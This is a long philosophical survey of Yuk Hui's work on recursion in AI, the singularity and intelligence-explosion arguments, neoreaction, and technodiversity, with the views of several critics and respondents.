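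A trained language model produces text one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Suppose that after "At night the" the model assigns "dog" a probability of 50 per cent and "cat" 40. The software draws "cat" and adds it to the text, so the next input is "At night the cat". Now "purrs" is fairly likely and "barks" very unlikely, whereas after "dog" it would have been the other way round. The model's output has become part of its input, but its parameters, which are billions of numbers like w, have not changed. When the next person types "At night the", the probability of "dog" will again be 50 per cent.

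People can also give the system feedback, for example by clicking a thumbs-down button when they dislike an answer. The click does not immediately change the model's parameters, but the company may store it and use it to train a later model.

| Operation | What returns, and to where | What an accident does | What lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The room's temperature, to the switch | Prompts a correction | Nothing |
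| Factorial | A result, to the calculation waiting for it | Spoils the answer | Nothing |
| Gradient descent | The adjusted number, to the rule that adjusts it | Changes later estimates | A new parameter value |
| Text generation | The latest token, to the model's input | Changes the rest of the text | The text, with the parameters as before |
| User feedback | A rating, to the company | May affect a later model | A record, if the company keeps one |

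### Are these one kind of operation?

In *The Thinking Machine*, a response to *Kant Machine*, Alex Taek-Gwang Lee (2026) objects that Hui turns such operations into stages of a single development, in which mechanical execution becomes feedback, feedback becomes learning, and learning becomes reflection. Hui wrote in 2019 that recursion "functions like a soul" (quoted in Erkan), and in *Kant Machine* he calls recursivity the soul of generative AI. Lee replies that operations can resemble each other without being identical. Each involves a return to some earlier state, but what returns and why differ from case to case.

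Lee takes his historical evidence from Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who in 1943 modelled the neuron as a device that either fires or does not. They showed that networks of such devices can carry out logical operations. If the connections form a loop, activity can keep circulating, and the network behaves as if it remembered. McCulloch and Pitts did not think this explained how a brain comes to remember. Lee argues that Hui should be as careful with recursion, which describes the form of memory or goal-seeking but does not explain their causes.

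He also wants to distinguish training, inference and user feedback. Training adjusts the model's parameters. *Inference*, which is running the trained model, normally doesn't change them. User feedback changes them only if an institution uses it in another round of training. Lee warns that writers who merge the three make AI look more autonomous than it is and overlook the workers, datasets and company decisions behind it.

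The calculations support most of this. A factorial and a step of gradient descent both refer back to something earlier, but only the second can benefit from an accident. ChatGPT normally doesn't learn from a conversation while it is going on, even if it is described as a recursive machine that integrates contingency. A correction typed into a chat can improve the next answer because it becomes part of the input. A new chat won't include the correction unless the company's software has saved a note of it and adds that note to the input.

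The term "recursivity" covers both factorials and learning, and a term that general explains little about either. Hui calls it a general term and says that recursion has different modalities, so he is not committed to the view that they are all the same. That is a fair defence of his vocabulary, but it does not make the term more informative.

His best reply would be to consider the operations together, since companies connect them. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model generates answers, a person or a program scores them, and an optimiser uses the scores to adjust the model's parameters. The surprises that training draws on come from the generated text. After the company releases the model, people use it in ways that nobody foresaw, and records of that use may help to train its successor. The whole circuit returns to its own results and changes itself, although no single operation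 in it does all of that. Hui was already moving in this direction when he described a shift from individual machines to technical systems that connect them. He also discusses the people in this circuit in the ChatGPT essay, where he says that learning machines still need humans to tell right decisions from wrong ones, and that companies hire cheap labour in developing countries to do it.

This reply answers the charge of confusion by treating a company, together with its models, workers and customers, as the recursive system. The company can break the loop by deciding not to train on what its customers write. Hui can still warn of cybernetic totalization, perhaps more convincingly, since the warning no longer requires the model itself to have anything like a soul. But he would have to give up the suggestion that machines become reflective as their loops grow more complex. Lee rejects that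 suggestion for the further reason that no machine gives itself its own law.

### Can recursion let anything in?

Luciana Parisi, who teaches literature at Duke University, has made a different objection. According to Parisi, a recursive system subsumes all contingencies and turns them into norms, and so colonises the future of thinking in advance. Tan takes up this objection in *Yuk Hui, 'Machine and Sovereignty'*, a review of Hui's 2024 book. Tan asks how Hui can keep recursion from using the unknown too, and finds that Hui has no definitive answer.

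Hui and Parisi agree about the danger, so the objection is to Hui's remedy. He hopes to think of recursivity in a way that goes beyond cybernetics without abandoning it. In the passage Tan quotes from *Machine and Sovereignty*, Hui imagines many fragments, each of which "recursively produces a small system" and joins the others through resonance. But if a recursive system turns whatever it meets into its own material, many small ones will presumably do the same in many places.

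To an extent, the delivery program supports Parisi and Tan's objection that more contingency does not open a system to what lies outside it. The program received the flood only as the number 5, and a strike or a driver's illness that caused the same delay would have looked the same. A hundred more floods would improve the estimate but bring the program no closer to the question of whether anyone should be driving in such weather.

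But recursion does not subsume *all* contingency. The program incorporated the delay but missed the flood. What it cannot represent stays outside the recursion, where people can still notice it. A dispatcher who sees the flood from the window can call back the vans. The threat is greater when no dispatcher remains, or when the company has told the dispatcher to follow the program.

Díaz Alva notes that Hui defines the contingent as the least probable, and argues that this makes contingency come to computers from human experience. Drawing on the media theorists M. Beatrice Fazi and Mark Hansen, he proposes that computation can itself produce something new, even when it works exactly as it should. This usefully corrects the idea that programs only repeat what programmers put into them. But it does little to answer Parisi, because a company can feed new outputs back into training as easily as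 it can feed in data about floods.

Hui's own answer to totalization is in the last chapter of *Recursivity and Contingency*, where he borrows the term *the inhuman* from the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard. He uses it for what a system cannot absorb, not for a human essence that machines lack. Erkan quotes his comparison with the blank margins of Chinese and Japanese painting and calligraphy, where the emptiness completes the work. A technical equivalent might be a decision to leave something unmeasured, or a rule against settling a case by its score. Engineers can build such limits, but a feedback loop gives them no reason to, and the profit motive discourages it when the loop is run for money. Hui looks for a reason to build them in cosmotechnics, by setting technology back within what he calls a broader, cosmic reality. His remedy therefore depends on his 2016 argument and inherits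 its difficulties, including the doubt about whether a view of the cosmos can change how a machine works.

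## 2020–2025: The singularity as the end point of a single history of technology

If there is only one kind of technology, societies can differ only in how much of it they have. People can then place every society on the same line, some ahead and some behind, and ask where the line leads. Hui (2019), in *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?*, calls this line the "global time-axis" of Western modernity, and he treats the singularity as a recent answer to where it ends.

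One of Hui's examples is Japan, which defeated Russia in the war of 1904–5. In 1931 the German writer Oswald Spengler complained that the "white" peoples had been wrong to give away their technical knowledge, because their former pupils could now teach them. Spengler resented Japan's success, but he measured it as an admirer would have, by how far Japan had followed Europe's path. Hui calls this process synchronisation, and he grants that it has let the whole world enjoy science and technology.

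Hui attributes the movement along the axis to a kind of humanism whose goal is to turn *Homo sapiens* into *Homo deus*, a godlike human, by speeding up technology. Its "apocalyptic end" has several names, including the singularity, the intelligence explosion and superintelligence. In the June 2020 interview *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots*, Hui opposed the unified global system that he associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. He wanted many new beginnings instead of a "quintessentially Western singularity".

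He also said there that Chinese thought is less goal-directed than Western thought. Daoists consider it senseless to ask what the biggest thing or the endpoint is, because there is always something beyond it. Hui allows for exceptions to such broad generalisations. One large exception is the Yellow Turbans, Daoist rebels who expected a new heaven to replace the old one and rose against the Han dynasty in 184 to bring it about.

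The argument has a gap, because the belief in one technology explains why people rank societies but not why they expect a final event. Countries can compare the length of their railways forever, for example, without expecting railway building to end.

To fill this gap, Hui (2020) turns to religion in *For a Planetary Thinking*, which discusses the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. About a century ago, Teilhard proposed that technology was wrapping the Earth in a layer of thought, the *noosphere*, which would converge in a "super brain". He saw this as the universal spread of Christian love, and he described the East as "anti-time and anti-evolution". Teilhard combined all the elements Hui objects to: a single technology, a single direction, and an end that is also a salvation. Some other forerunners of the singularity idea were mathematicians.

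### A way out of politics

Neoreactionaries reject democracy and equality, which they blame on the Enlightenment, and some of them want to run the state like a business. Hui (2017) discusses Thiel, the programmer Curtis Yarvin and the British philosopher Nick Land in *On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries*. He diagnoses neoreactionaries with what Hegel called *unhappy consciousness*, the state of a mind that feels a contradiction but cannot resolve it through thought. The contradiction here is that the West started globalisation but no longer profits from it as it used to.

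Superintelligence looks like an exit from politics because a clever enough planner would make voting and bargaining unnecessary. Thiel compared strong AI to "a cosmic lottery ticket" that could bring either utopia or our replacement by machines. The comparison suits Hui's argument because a ticket holder can only wait for the draw. Land attacks the Enlightenment for its universalism, but Hui answers that Land has a universalism of his own, in which one intelligent machine absorbs every difference between cultures.

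That seems right about Land. Whether it applies to people who fear superintelligence is much less clear, since many of them want more politics, in the form of laws, inspections and treaties. Hui says little about them in his essay. A footnote even lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for warning that superintelligence could kill everyone, among neoreaction's main thinkers, although Yudkowsky has disowned the movement.

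By the time of the second essay, these ideas had reached the White House. Hui (2025), in *On the Recurrence of Neoreactionaries*, attributes this to Vice President J. D. Vance's ties to Yarvin and Thiel. He describes their vision as a "post-singularity future" in which human politics gives way to planning by a greater intelligence. He does not expect a rival power to offer anything different, because East and West, he writes, are developing "the same plan, the same technology" and the same philosophy of history. Hui objects to placing all technological development on a single axis, so his criticism would still apply if a Chinese company took the lead by building the first superintelligence.

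Hui's position on superintelligence is milder than his tone suggests. In 2017 he wrote that people should not completely reject its possibility, but should refuse to surrender to a destiny supposedly predetermined by technology.

### Löwith, Blumenberg and the end of the world

An older German argument about the origin of the modern belief in progress lies behind all this. In *Meaning in History* (1949), Karl Löwith argued that modern philosophies of history are a secular form of *eschatology*, the doctrine that history moves toward a final event. Many Greeks and Romans thought of time as a cycle in which cities rise and fall, while Jews and Christians expected history to happen once and end in judgement and redemption. Löwith thought that Hegel and Marx kept the structure of this Jewish and Christian story but changed its content. In Marx, for example, the proletariat takes the place of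 a chosen people, and the classless society that of the kingdom of God.

Löwith's contemporary Jacob Taubes went further. Triple Ampersand (2021) quotes his claim that the familiar division of history into ancient, medieval and modern is a secular extension of Joachim of Fiore's medieval prophecy of three ages, those of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit. In light of Löwith's argument, Kurzweil's history seems to resemble this prophecy, though it has six epochs instead of three. In the last of them, intelligence spreads through the universe and wakes it up.

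Hans Blumenberg replied to Löwith in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). He argued that the Last Judgement breaks into history from outside, whereas progress comes from work people are already doing. Astronomers needed observations from many generations, so each generation could expect the next to know more without expecting a final day. Blumenberg admitted that the idea of progress later grew into a theory of all history. He thought this happened because Christianity had left behind the question of what history as a whole is for, and modern thinkers felt obliged to answer it with an idea developed for a narrower purpose.

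In his 2023 essay on ChatGPT, Hui draws an analogy with Blumenberg's argument that calling modernity a disguised theology hides what is new about modernity. Hui says that images of the end times likewise hide what is new about AI. Someone who sees a robot revolt in a chatbot will not ask how the chatbot works, and so will miss the recursive operation that Hui considers new.

This warning is sensible, but it counts against part of Hui's own argument. When he calls the singularity the apocalyptic end of the Western time-axis, he is doing what Löwith did, and a reader who accepts the label may feel no need to ask how such machines would work. By Blumenberg's standard, a forecast that AI systems will speed up AI research is an ordinary claim about progress, because it extends work already under way in laboratories. It becomes eschatology when the forecaster adds that this event will settle what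 human history was for. Kurzweil adds something like that, but many forecasters don't.

### Three proposals

The 2023 essay ends with three proposals. The first is to suspend "the anthropomorphic stereotyping of machines" rather than the development of AI. Hui wants people to treat machines as prostheses that extend what their users can do, and he mentions the economist Amartya Sen, who judges a society by what its members are actually able to do and be. The second is to understand present technology in relation to different human lives, so that together they maintain a diversity of species, ways of thinking and technologies. The third is to free reason from the apocalyptic view of history, including its secular version in Alexandre Kojève and Francis Fukuyama, who both wrote of an end of history.

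Hui published this about three months after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and his first proposal reads like an answer to it. He gives almost no argument against a pause, only a comparison with trains, cars and aeroplanes, which once frightened people too, though he notes that few now fear losing control of them.

The comparison with aeroplanes works against Hui. In 2019, aviation authorities around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes in which a control system had wrongly pushed the nose down. Their reason for stopping didn't depend on a theory of the end of history, and a pause in AI development can rest on the same kind of reason. Hui has shown at most that apocalyptic reasons for a pause are bad ones.

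Hui's general reason for preferring to redirect technology rather than stop it comes from school physics. Acceleration is a change of velocity over time, and velocity includes direction, so a car that rounds a bend at a steady 50 kilometres an hour is accelerating. Hui asks why technology could not also accelerate by changing direction. He distinguishes this from both the sociologist Hartmut Rosa's call to slow down and Land's wish to go faster along the same road. The image is helpful, but a driver can only turn where there is another road, so the proposal assumes that there are several technologies, which the 2016 book set out to establish. It also leaves open what a driver should do while the steering is unreliable, when most drivers would slow down first.

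### The argument for an intelligence explosion

Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, gave the classic argument for what he called an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could begin a series of machines, each designing a better one.

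Good's paper partly supports Hui's reading. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, which sounds somewhat like a promise of salvation. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, and he was wrong. But he mentions neither God nor the goal of history in the argument itself.

David Chalmers restated it in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), with "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far above us as we are above mice. Slightly shortened, it runs:

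1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

A *defeater* is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to make better ones, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers suggests reading "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades.

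The third premise depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Suppose a machine is 10 per cent better at designing machines than its human designers were, and each new generation improves on the last by another 10 per cent. Then the eighth generation is more than twice as good as the original designers (1.1 to the power of 8 is about 2.14), and the twenty-fifth is nearly eleven times as good. If each gain is instead half the previous one (10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on), the machines never get more than about 21 per cent better than the original designers. Both series are recursive, in that each machine helps to make the next, but only the first grows without limit.

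Hui doesn't address all the premises equally, but he has a substantive doubt about the first. In 2023 he wrote that machines have a basic kind of reflection that is "purely formal", and that they can move toward the singularity only by dealing with content, meaning roughly what the symbols are about. He has since questioned the method too. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui* (2026), he disputes that larger datasets will automatically produce more intelligent machines, citing "Funes the Memorious", Jorge Luis Borges's story about a man who remembers everything and can barely form a general idea.

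These are fair points against anyone who thinks that data alone is enough. They are weaker against Good, who does not specify how people will build the first machine. An intelligence explosion also requires AI research, and much of that work is writing programs and checking whether a score went up. Formal reflection should be useful for this work if it is useful at all. A machine might therefore speed up AI research considerably even if it had a poor grasp of things like what a funeral means.

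Hui's theory of recursive machines supports the case for a singularity on the second and third premises. In the 2023 essay, he says that a linear machine can't increase the speed of its reasoning exponentially without a radical hardware upgrade, and he presents recursive machines as the key to how AI develops. He doesn't conclude that recursive machines will take off, but he removes one reason to think they couldn't. The premises depend on whether the gains from recursion grow or shrink, and Hui gives no account of this.

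The 2025 essay also makes the singularity easier to dismiss than it should be. Hui describes a vision in which machines acquire consciousness and "consequently" surpass humans in intelligence. Some neoreactionaries may believe this, but Good's argument does not require consciousness, since a machine that designs better chips does so whether or not it is conscious. A note in a reprint of Hui's interview defines the singularity too broadly, as the point at which machines or enhanced brains surpass human intelligence. AI+ would meet that definition even if improvement stopped there.

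His critique bears mainly on the words "absent defeaters", which make the conclusion conditional. People who treat the singularity as destiny tend to drop that condition. Societies can decline to build a machine, or build something else. But this is difficult, Hui writes, because China or Russia would lose their competitive edge if they slowed down. He asks who can escape the competition to master AI when everyone identifies progress with a single line of technology, and answers that people must first stop equating the two. A game theorist would reply that two rivals can both doubt that AI is progress and still race, as long as each fears what the other will do with it.

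### The record to late 2026

In June 2023, Hui called the singularity a myth "so far", and a misleading and harmful one "when presented as the near future". Because of these two qualifications, evidence can count for or against his claim, which would otherwise sound like a verdict on the idea itself.

By late 2026, AI systems were doing a good deal of AI research. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration*, announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, with people still setting the priorities. Both companies have an interest in reporting such progress, and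 the results of an independent test were less favourable. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

This is not yet an explosion. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its own pace of progress, and a small calculation suggests why that is compatible with its other figure. If machines did 26 per cent of the work in no time at all, and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74 per cent of the original time. The pace would rise by about 35 per cent. To double it, the machines would have to take over half of the work, and do it instantly. (This treats the percentage as a share of working time, which is a simplification.)

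The same calculation shows why the present pace is a poor guide, since at 90 per cent the pace would be ten times the original. A September 2026 paper by more than twenty researchers described tentative extrapolations in which AI could, by the middle of 2028, automate research projects that take months. Such extrapolations have often failed, as Good's did, but they rest on measurements, and the people who make them usually say how they could be wrong.

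So Hui was right in 2023 to object to presenting the singularity as an established fact about the next few years, and the objection still holds. But "myth" now seems too strong a word for the possibility of a singularity. His condition about content has also become harder to apply, because he gave no test for it. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues may have failed because they lacked the kind of judgement he has in mind, or agents a version or two later might have succeeded.

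### What the origin of an idea can show

Even if Löwith is right, and the idea of the singularity descends from the Book of Revelation, that would not make the forecast false. Johannes Kepler looked for laws of planetary motion partly because he believed that God had arranged the heavens geometrically, and astronomers use his laws without sharing that belief. If people believed in an intelligence explosion only because they had grown up with stories about the end of the world, learning this should make them less confident. But if there is an argument for it, that argument has to be judged by its premises.

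The French computer scientist and philosopher Jean-Gabriel Ganascia does more of this than Hui. In *Le Mythe de la Singularité* (2017), he too finds a religious pattern in the singularity, but he compares it to Gnosticism, the ancient belief that the spirit is trapped in a flawed creation and that knowledge will free it. He also attacks the evidence. Kurzweil relied heavily on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Ganascia objects that nothing guarantees this past trend will continue, and that it is odd to predict a complete break in history by assuming that a trend will continue unbroken.

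The first objection is sound. The second is weaker, because a steady change can have a sudden effect, as when water heats by a degree a minute and then boils. Neither addresses Good's argument, which was based on what a designer of machines could do, not on a curve. Ganascia and Hui agree most closely about the industry. Ganascia compares technology companies that warn about AI to firefighters who start fires, and suspects that talk of a distant catastrophe distracts the public from the power these companies are taking over from states.

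The most useful part of Hui's critique is his version of this point, that humans live inside the industry's "self-fulfilling prophecy of replacement". Companies announce the end of one job after another. If students hear that machines will replace translators, fewer of them will study translation. Publishers who then can't find a translator will buy the software, and the prediction will seem to have been correct all along. Hui compares the process to Gregory Bateson's description of an alcoholic, for whom one glass is a reason for the next, and who may stop only after hitting bottom.

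The difficulty is that a self-fulfilling prophecy comes true. If belief in the singularity leads companies to spend more on automating research, it makes an intelligence explosion more likely, and calling the singularity a myth misses the danger that believing in it could help bring it about. Hui could answer that belief affects only some parts of the forecast. It can change how much money and talent go into the attempt, how many translators there are and whether governments think they have a choice. But it can't make each improvement in a machine bigger than the last if the problems get harder faster than the machines get better.

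## 2020–2024: Planetary computation, the state and the case for technodiversity

A government that wanted to leave the race for superintelligence would need a different technology to work on and some protection from rivals who stayed in. Both needs are political. In *For a Planetary Thinking* (2020), Hui proposed *technodiversity*, the existence of several kinds of technology that differ in purpose and concept, as a counterpart to the diversity of species. In *Machine and Sovereignty* (2024), he asked which political form could sustain it. He rejected the nation-state and the bloc of states, both of which he thinks a planetary politics has to surpass. In the preface, he calls Hegel and Carl Schmitt, who defended these two forms, his "philosophical adversaries". He wrote much of the book during the pandemic, after moving from Europe to Hong Kong.

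### The state as a machine

The American historian Lewis Mumford (1895–1990) argued that the first great machine consisted of people. To build a pyramid, an Egyptian king needed thousands of labourers with fixed tasks, scribes to keep count of them and priests to tell them why they should obey. Mumford called this kind of organisation a *megamachine*. Engines and computers have since replaced many of these people, but someone still has to coordinate the whole and justify it.

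Hui applies the term to every political form, including the Greek city, the empire and the modern state. Each form, he argues, relies on a *political epistemology*, a model of knowledge that people carry over into politics and that makes the form seem rational. Thomas Hobbes, for example, began *Leviathan* (1651) by comparing the state to an automaton with a spring for a heart and wheels for joints. Someone who accepts the comparison will find it natural that one sovereign sets all the parts in motion and regard a self-governing town as a defect. Ernst Kapp, a nineteenth-century follower of Hegel, took the organism as his model instead. *Machine and Sovereignty* quotes his view that "the more organically a state governs itself, the freer it is".

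This method explains how people defend a regime better than it explains why they have it. Kapp used the organism to argue for liberty, but fascists in the next century called the nation a body to demand obedience from its members. The models still matter in practice. Officials who think of society as a feedback system will treat a late statistic as a fault to repair and will hardly wonder whether the state should be collecting it.

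### Hegel's border

In Hegel's state, families and markets pursue their own interests, and a class of educated civil servants keeps any one interest from taking over. De Boer (2025) explains in *Technology and the Task of Planetary Thought*, a review of Hui's book, that Hegel also thought there had to be several states, because a single state would treat its own peculiarities as absolute.

But for Hegel, this organic unity stops at the state's border. He accepted no judge above the states, so when two of them disagree and neither gives way, they settle the dispute by war. Hui thinks Hegel mistook one stage of political history for the last one. Cities and empires once seemed final too, and people may yet find a political form in which to reason together as inhabitants of one planet.

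AI could make states more efficient without removing this limit. Hui describes two paths for cybernetics. In the first, a network of AI systems takes over administration and planning from Hegel's civil servants. Suppose two neighbouring countries automate their water authorities, and each system learns to store as much water as it can from a shared river before the dry season. Both authorities would perform better by their own measures, but the country downstream would still run out of water. The second path leads to a "digital earth" that transcends the nation-state. Hui thinks the first path has made the second look almost impractical, since the twenty-first century so far is "still a century of nationalism".

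He is friendlier to cybernetics here than he was in 2019. He now says that people are wrong to equate it with surveillance, and he cites the biologist Francisco Varela, who distinguished the aims of two of its founders. John von Neumann was interested in exact decision rules and control, while Wiener cared about the autonomy of living things and their ability to create a world of their own. This suggests that cybernetics had more than one tradition, although an engineer who sides with Wiener still has to find customers for systems designed around autonomy.

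### Schmitt's bloc

Carl Schmitt (1888–1985), a German jurist who joined the Nazi party in 1933, defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, a situation in which normal law no longer applies. Someone has to make that decision because no statute can list every emergency in advance. Most interpreters call this a political theology, because the exception interrupts the law as a miracle interrupts nature. According to de Boer, Hui reads it as a vitalist theory in which the sovereign's decision is the soul of the political machine and keeps the state from becoming mere administration. On that reading, Schmitt is relevant to automated government because even a perfect program for running a country would not determine who has the authority to turn it off.

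Schmitt also thought that technology had made the ordinary state too small. In 1939 he proposed the *Großraum* ("great space"), a region from which one leading power excludes outside powers. His model was the Monroe Doctrine of 1823, with which the United States warned European governments off the Americas. Several such blocs would prevent any single empire from ruling the world. Hui shares the wish for plurality but objects that the Großraum is still "an enlarged state" and that nothing in it keeps the blocs different from one another.

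Schmitt deserves harsher criticism than that. He presented the idea about two weeks after German troops marched into Prague, and for the Czechs, a world of several blocs meant having to obey Germany within one of them. Kyoto School philosophers later borrowed the idea for Japan's wartime empire, and the Russian ideologue Alexander Dugin has borrowed it for Eurasia.

Computer chips illustrate Hui's own objection most clearly. In the notes to *Machine and Sovereignty*, he discusses the Mate 60 Pro, a phone Huawei launched in 2023, when American sanctions were meant to keep advanced chips out of China. Many Chinese citizens celebrated the breakthrough, and Hui thought Washington might respond with even tighter restrictions. The sanctions pushed China towards independence, but they also led its engineers to work hard on making the same kind of chip they could no longer buy.

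The Soviet Union had a similar experience. The historian Slava Gerovitch, whom Hui cites, describes how American AI researchers compared thinking to finding a way through a maze, while Soviet critics replied that the harder part is working out what the maze looks like. The Soviet view is one of the better candidates for technodiversity in the history of AI. But from the late 1960s, the Soviet government modelled its main line of computers on IBM's, largely because it was cheaper to build machines that could run IBM's software, even though the country led a bloc and had its own philosophy.

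### Three kinds of diversity

If borders do not keep technologies different, Hui has to find something else that does. He rejects multiculturalism, which he sees as continuing an Enlightenment tolerance that "always waits for the moment of intolerance". *Machine and Sovereignty* instead offers a matrix of biodiversity, *noodiversity* (from the Greek *nous*, mind) and technodiversity, taken from the 2020 essay.

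Hui uses "biodiversity" to mean both the number of species and the environments that let them live together. Plants and animals quickly took over the places that people abandoned after the Chernobyl and Fukushima disasters, so if only the number of species mattered, human extinction might be good policy. He therefore considers the biologist E. O. Wilson's plan to turn half the planet into a reserve right but insufficient, and politically naive.

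Noodiversity covers the cosmologies, customs and values that come from particular places. Hui takes an example from Wilson, who thought there could be an Ecuadorian or a Kenyan biology. Each would focus on species that live nowhere else, and the results would still be useful to biologists everywhere.

Hui thinks technodiversity supports the other two kinds of diversity, of thought and of species, because people think with tools that store their memory and because tools shape how people treat other species. A village can hardly keep its own way of farming as a mere idea if everyone buys the same seed and pesticide. He notes that a pesticide attacks an insect's chemistry in the same way everywhere but can be beneficial in one place and disastrous in another. The Indian environmentalist Vandana Shiva calls the habit of ignoring such differences a "monoculture of the mind", and Hui calls the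 result *monotechnology*, one kind of technology that is treated as the only option.

Rice farming on Bali supports this part of his argument better than his own examples do. For centuries, the priests of the island's water temples helped set the dates on which neighbouring farmers flooded their fields and left them fallow. In the 1970s the Indonesian government pressed farmers to plant new varieties of rice as often as they could. Neighbouring fields no longer lay fallow at the same time, so pests could always move to another crop, and they multiplied. The anthropologist J. Stephen Lansing argued that the temples had been controlling pests and sharing out water, while development officials saw only religion. The ritual calendar was a technology that incorporated a view of the cosmos and a duty to one's neighbours.

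Lansing also built a computer model of the island that included no goddess. Simulated farmers who copied their more successful neighbours arrived at a schedule close to that of the temples. So people can explain in universal terms why the system worked, even though the experts who planned in those terms hadn't thought of it. This explanation gives people who don't share the cosmology a reason to protect the practice.

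A review in the Chinese magazine *Dushu*, which Hui quotes on his page for the book, calls technodiversity a survival strategy and compares it to the biodiversity that makes an ecosystem resilient. A software failure in July 2024 gives this comparison some support. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. However, having more suppliers of the same kind of program would have limited that damage without requiring a different cosmology. Hui also gives no unit for counting kinds of technology, whereas biologists can count species and genes.

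When Hui discusses software, he talks more about power than about the cosmos. Android attracted many programmers as an open-source project, but Google still decides which applications stay and which phones can install an update. Hui says that users *adapt* to such systems, and he wants people to *adopt* technology instead, as a means to their own ends. On this account, a town that ran its own messaging service by its own rules would gain something even if it used the same code as everyone else. This aim is attractive, but it is self-government, which Hui tends to conflate with technodiversity.

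### Could a different technology survive?

Hui himself raises a military objection. A region that develops its own kind of technology may be vulnerable to a neighbour with better weapons, as the Paris Commune was in 1871, when the French army destroyed it with Prussian help. The region would therefore have to build those weapons too, and so return to the competition it had hoped to leave.

Hui's answer starts from a speech that Henri Bergson gave in 1914. Bergson regarded tools as artificial organs and said that industry had suddenly enlarged humanity's body while its soul stayed the same size. *Organology*, a word borrowed from music, is the study of such organs. Hui concludes that wars arise when a society fails to absorb the organs it has grown, and calls war "the triumph of the homogeneity of machines".

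The Opium Wars, which are central to his 2016 book, suggest the opposite. Britain had an iron steamship that could tow its warships upriver, and China had nothing like it. This difference in technology made Britain's victory easier and did not prevent the war. Similar weapons can even discourage fighting, as many historians think nuclear weapons did between the United States and the Soviet Union.

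Hui's final reply to the objection is that if people keep reasoning this way, they will be unable to imagine any future except self-destruction. He argues that since people have the agency to adopt technologies, they should also have the agency to renounce some. This argument explains why a solution would be welcome but does not provide one. States do sometimes renounce technologies, and most gave up biological weapons under a 1972 convention. However, the Soviet Union signed it and kept making them in secret, which suggests that renunciation needs inspectors as well as resolve. Hui also follows Kant in hoping that trade will teach states to regulate their own behaviour, but Britain and Germany went to war in the year of Bergson's speech despite being major trading partners.

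### Bratton's planetary design

The American design theorist Benjamin Bratton starts from many of the same facts and reaches a very different conclusion. In *The Stack* (2016), he describes planetary computation, the world's computing considered as one infrastructure, as an "accidental megastructure" with six layers. Someone who orders a taxi through a phone app is a *User* at an *Interface*. The request goes to a data centre in the *Cloud*, which matches the phone's *Address* with that of a car in the *City*. All of this runs on minerals and energy from the *Earth*.

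These layers cut across national borders and sometimes compete with them. In 2010 a Nicaraguan commander moved troops onto land claimed by Costa Rica and cited Google Maps, which had misplaced the border. Bratton, like Hui, takes from Schmitt the question of how technologies divide space, and he asks who divides the Cloud.

According to Tan, Hui cites Bratton's Stack to show where the Großraum fails in the digital realm, because the platforms both oppose sovereignty and depend on it. In the preface to *Machine and Sovereignty*, Hui thanks the Berggruen Institute for supporting his research on the planetary in 2021 and 2022. The institute also backed Antikythera, Bratton's research programme on planetary computation.

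Bratton wants people to redesign the planetary system deliberately, and in *The Terraforming* (2019) he extends this to the climate. He points out that people know about climate change only because of planetary computation, with its satellites, sensors and models. This is awkward for Hui's case for technodiversity, because incompatible ways of measuring would make the ecological crisis harder to see. Scientists can compare the carbon dioxide over Hawaii with that over Antarctica, for example, because both stations calibrate their instruments to a common scale.

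Hui need not object to that much uniformity, since societies could measure the air the same way and still farm and build differently. He and Bratton disagree about what should follow from the measurements. Bratton thinks a planetary problem requires planetary design, whereas Hui would expect such a design to repeat the single history of technology that he rejects. On climate, Bratton has the stronger argument, because emissions from every locality mix in one atmosphere and Hui does not explain how separate localities would reduce them. But Bratton is much less convincing on who would have the authority to design a planet for everyone else.

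### What diplomats would do

Diplomats now bargain mostly over trade and security. Hui proposes an *epistemological diplomacy* in which they would set up programmes to help different places develop their own knowledge and technology, partly through non-state channels. A government would presumably explain what it wants technology to do and which local knowledge it hopes to keep, and ask other governments to accommodate these aims.

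Hui draws on two earlier utopias. The Japanese philosopher Kojin Karatani imagined a country that gives its military sovereignty to the United Nations as a gift. In 1800 J. G. Fichte proposed that a state should close itself to foreign trade but continue scientific exchange. As Tan explains, Hui combines the two and considers whether science and technology could themselves be gifts between nations. The closest equivalent in AI is when a company publishes its model's parameters for anyone to run and change. A hospital abroad can use the model without asking permission, but it receives the giver's kind of technology, and the giver may gain influence.

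Tan objects that gifts between states do not escape the system of sovereign powers. She follows Jacques Derrida, who held that a true gift expects no return, so a gift meant to build reciprocal relations is already an exchange. Hui describes sovereignty as having both a "totalizing tendency" and the power to shield a place from outside forces. He needs that protection for localities to remain different, but Tan doubts that sovereignty can provide it without the totalizing tendency. As she did with recursion and contingency, she worries that what Hui relies on to open a system can also close it.

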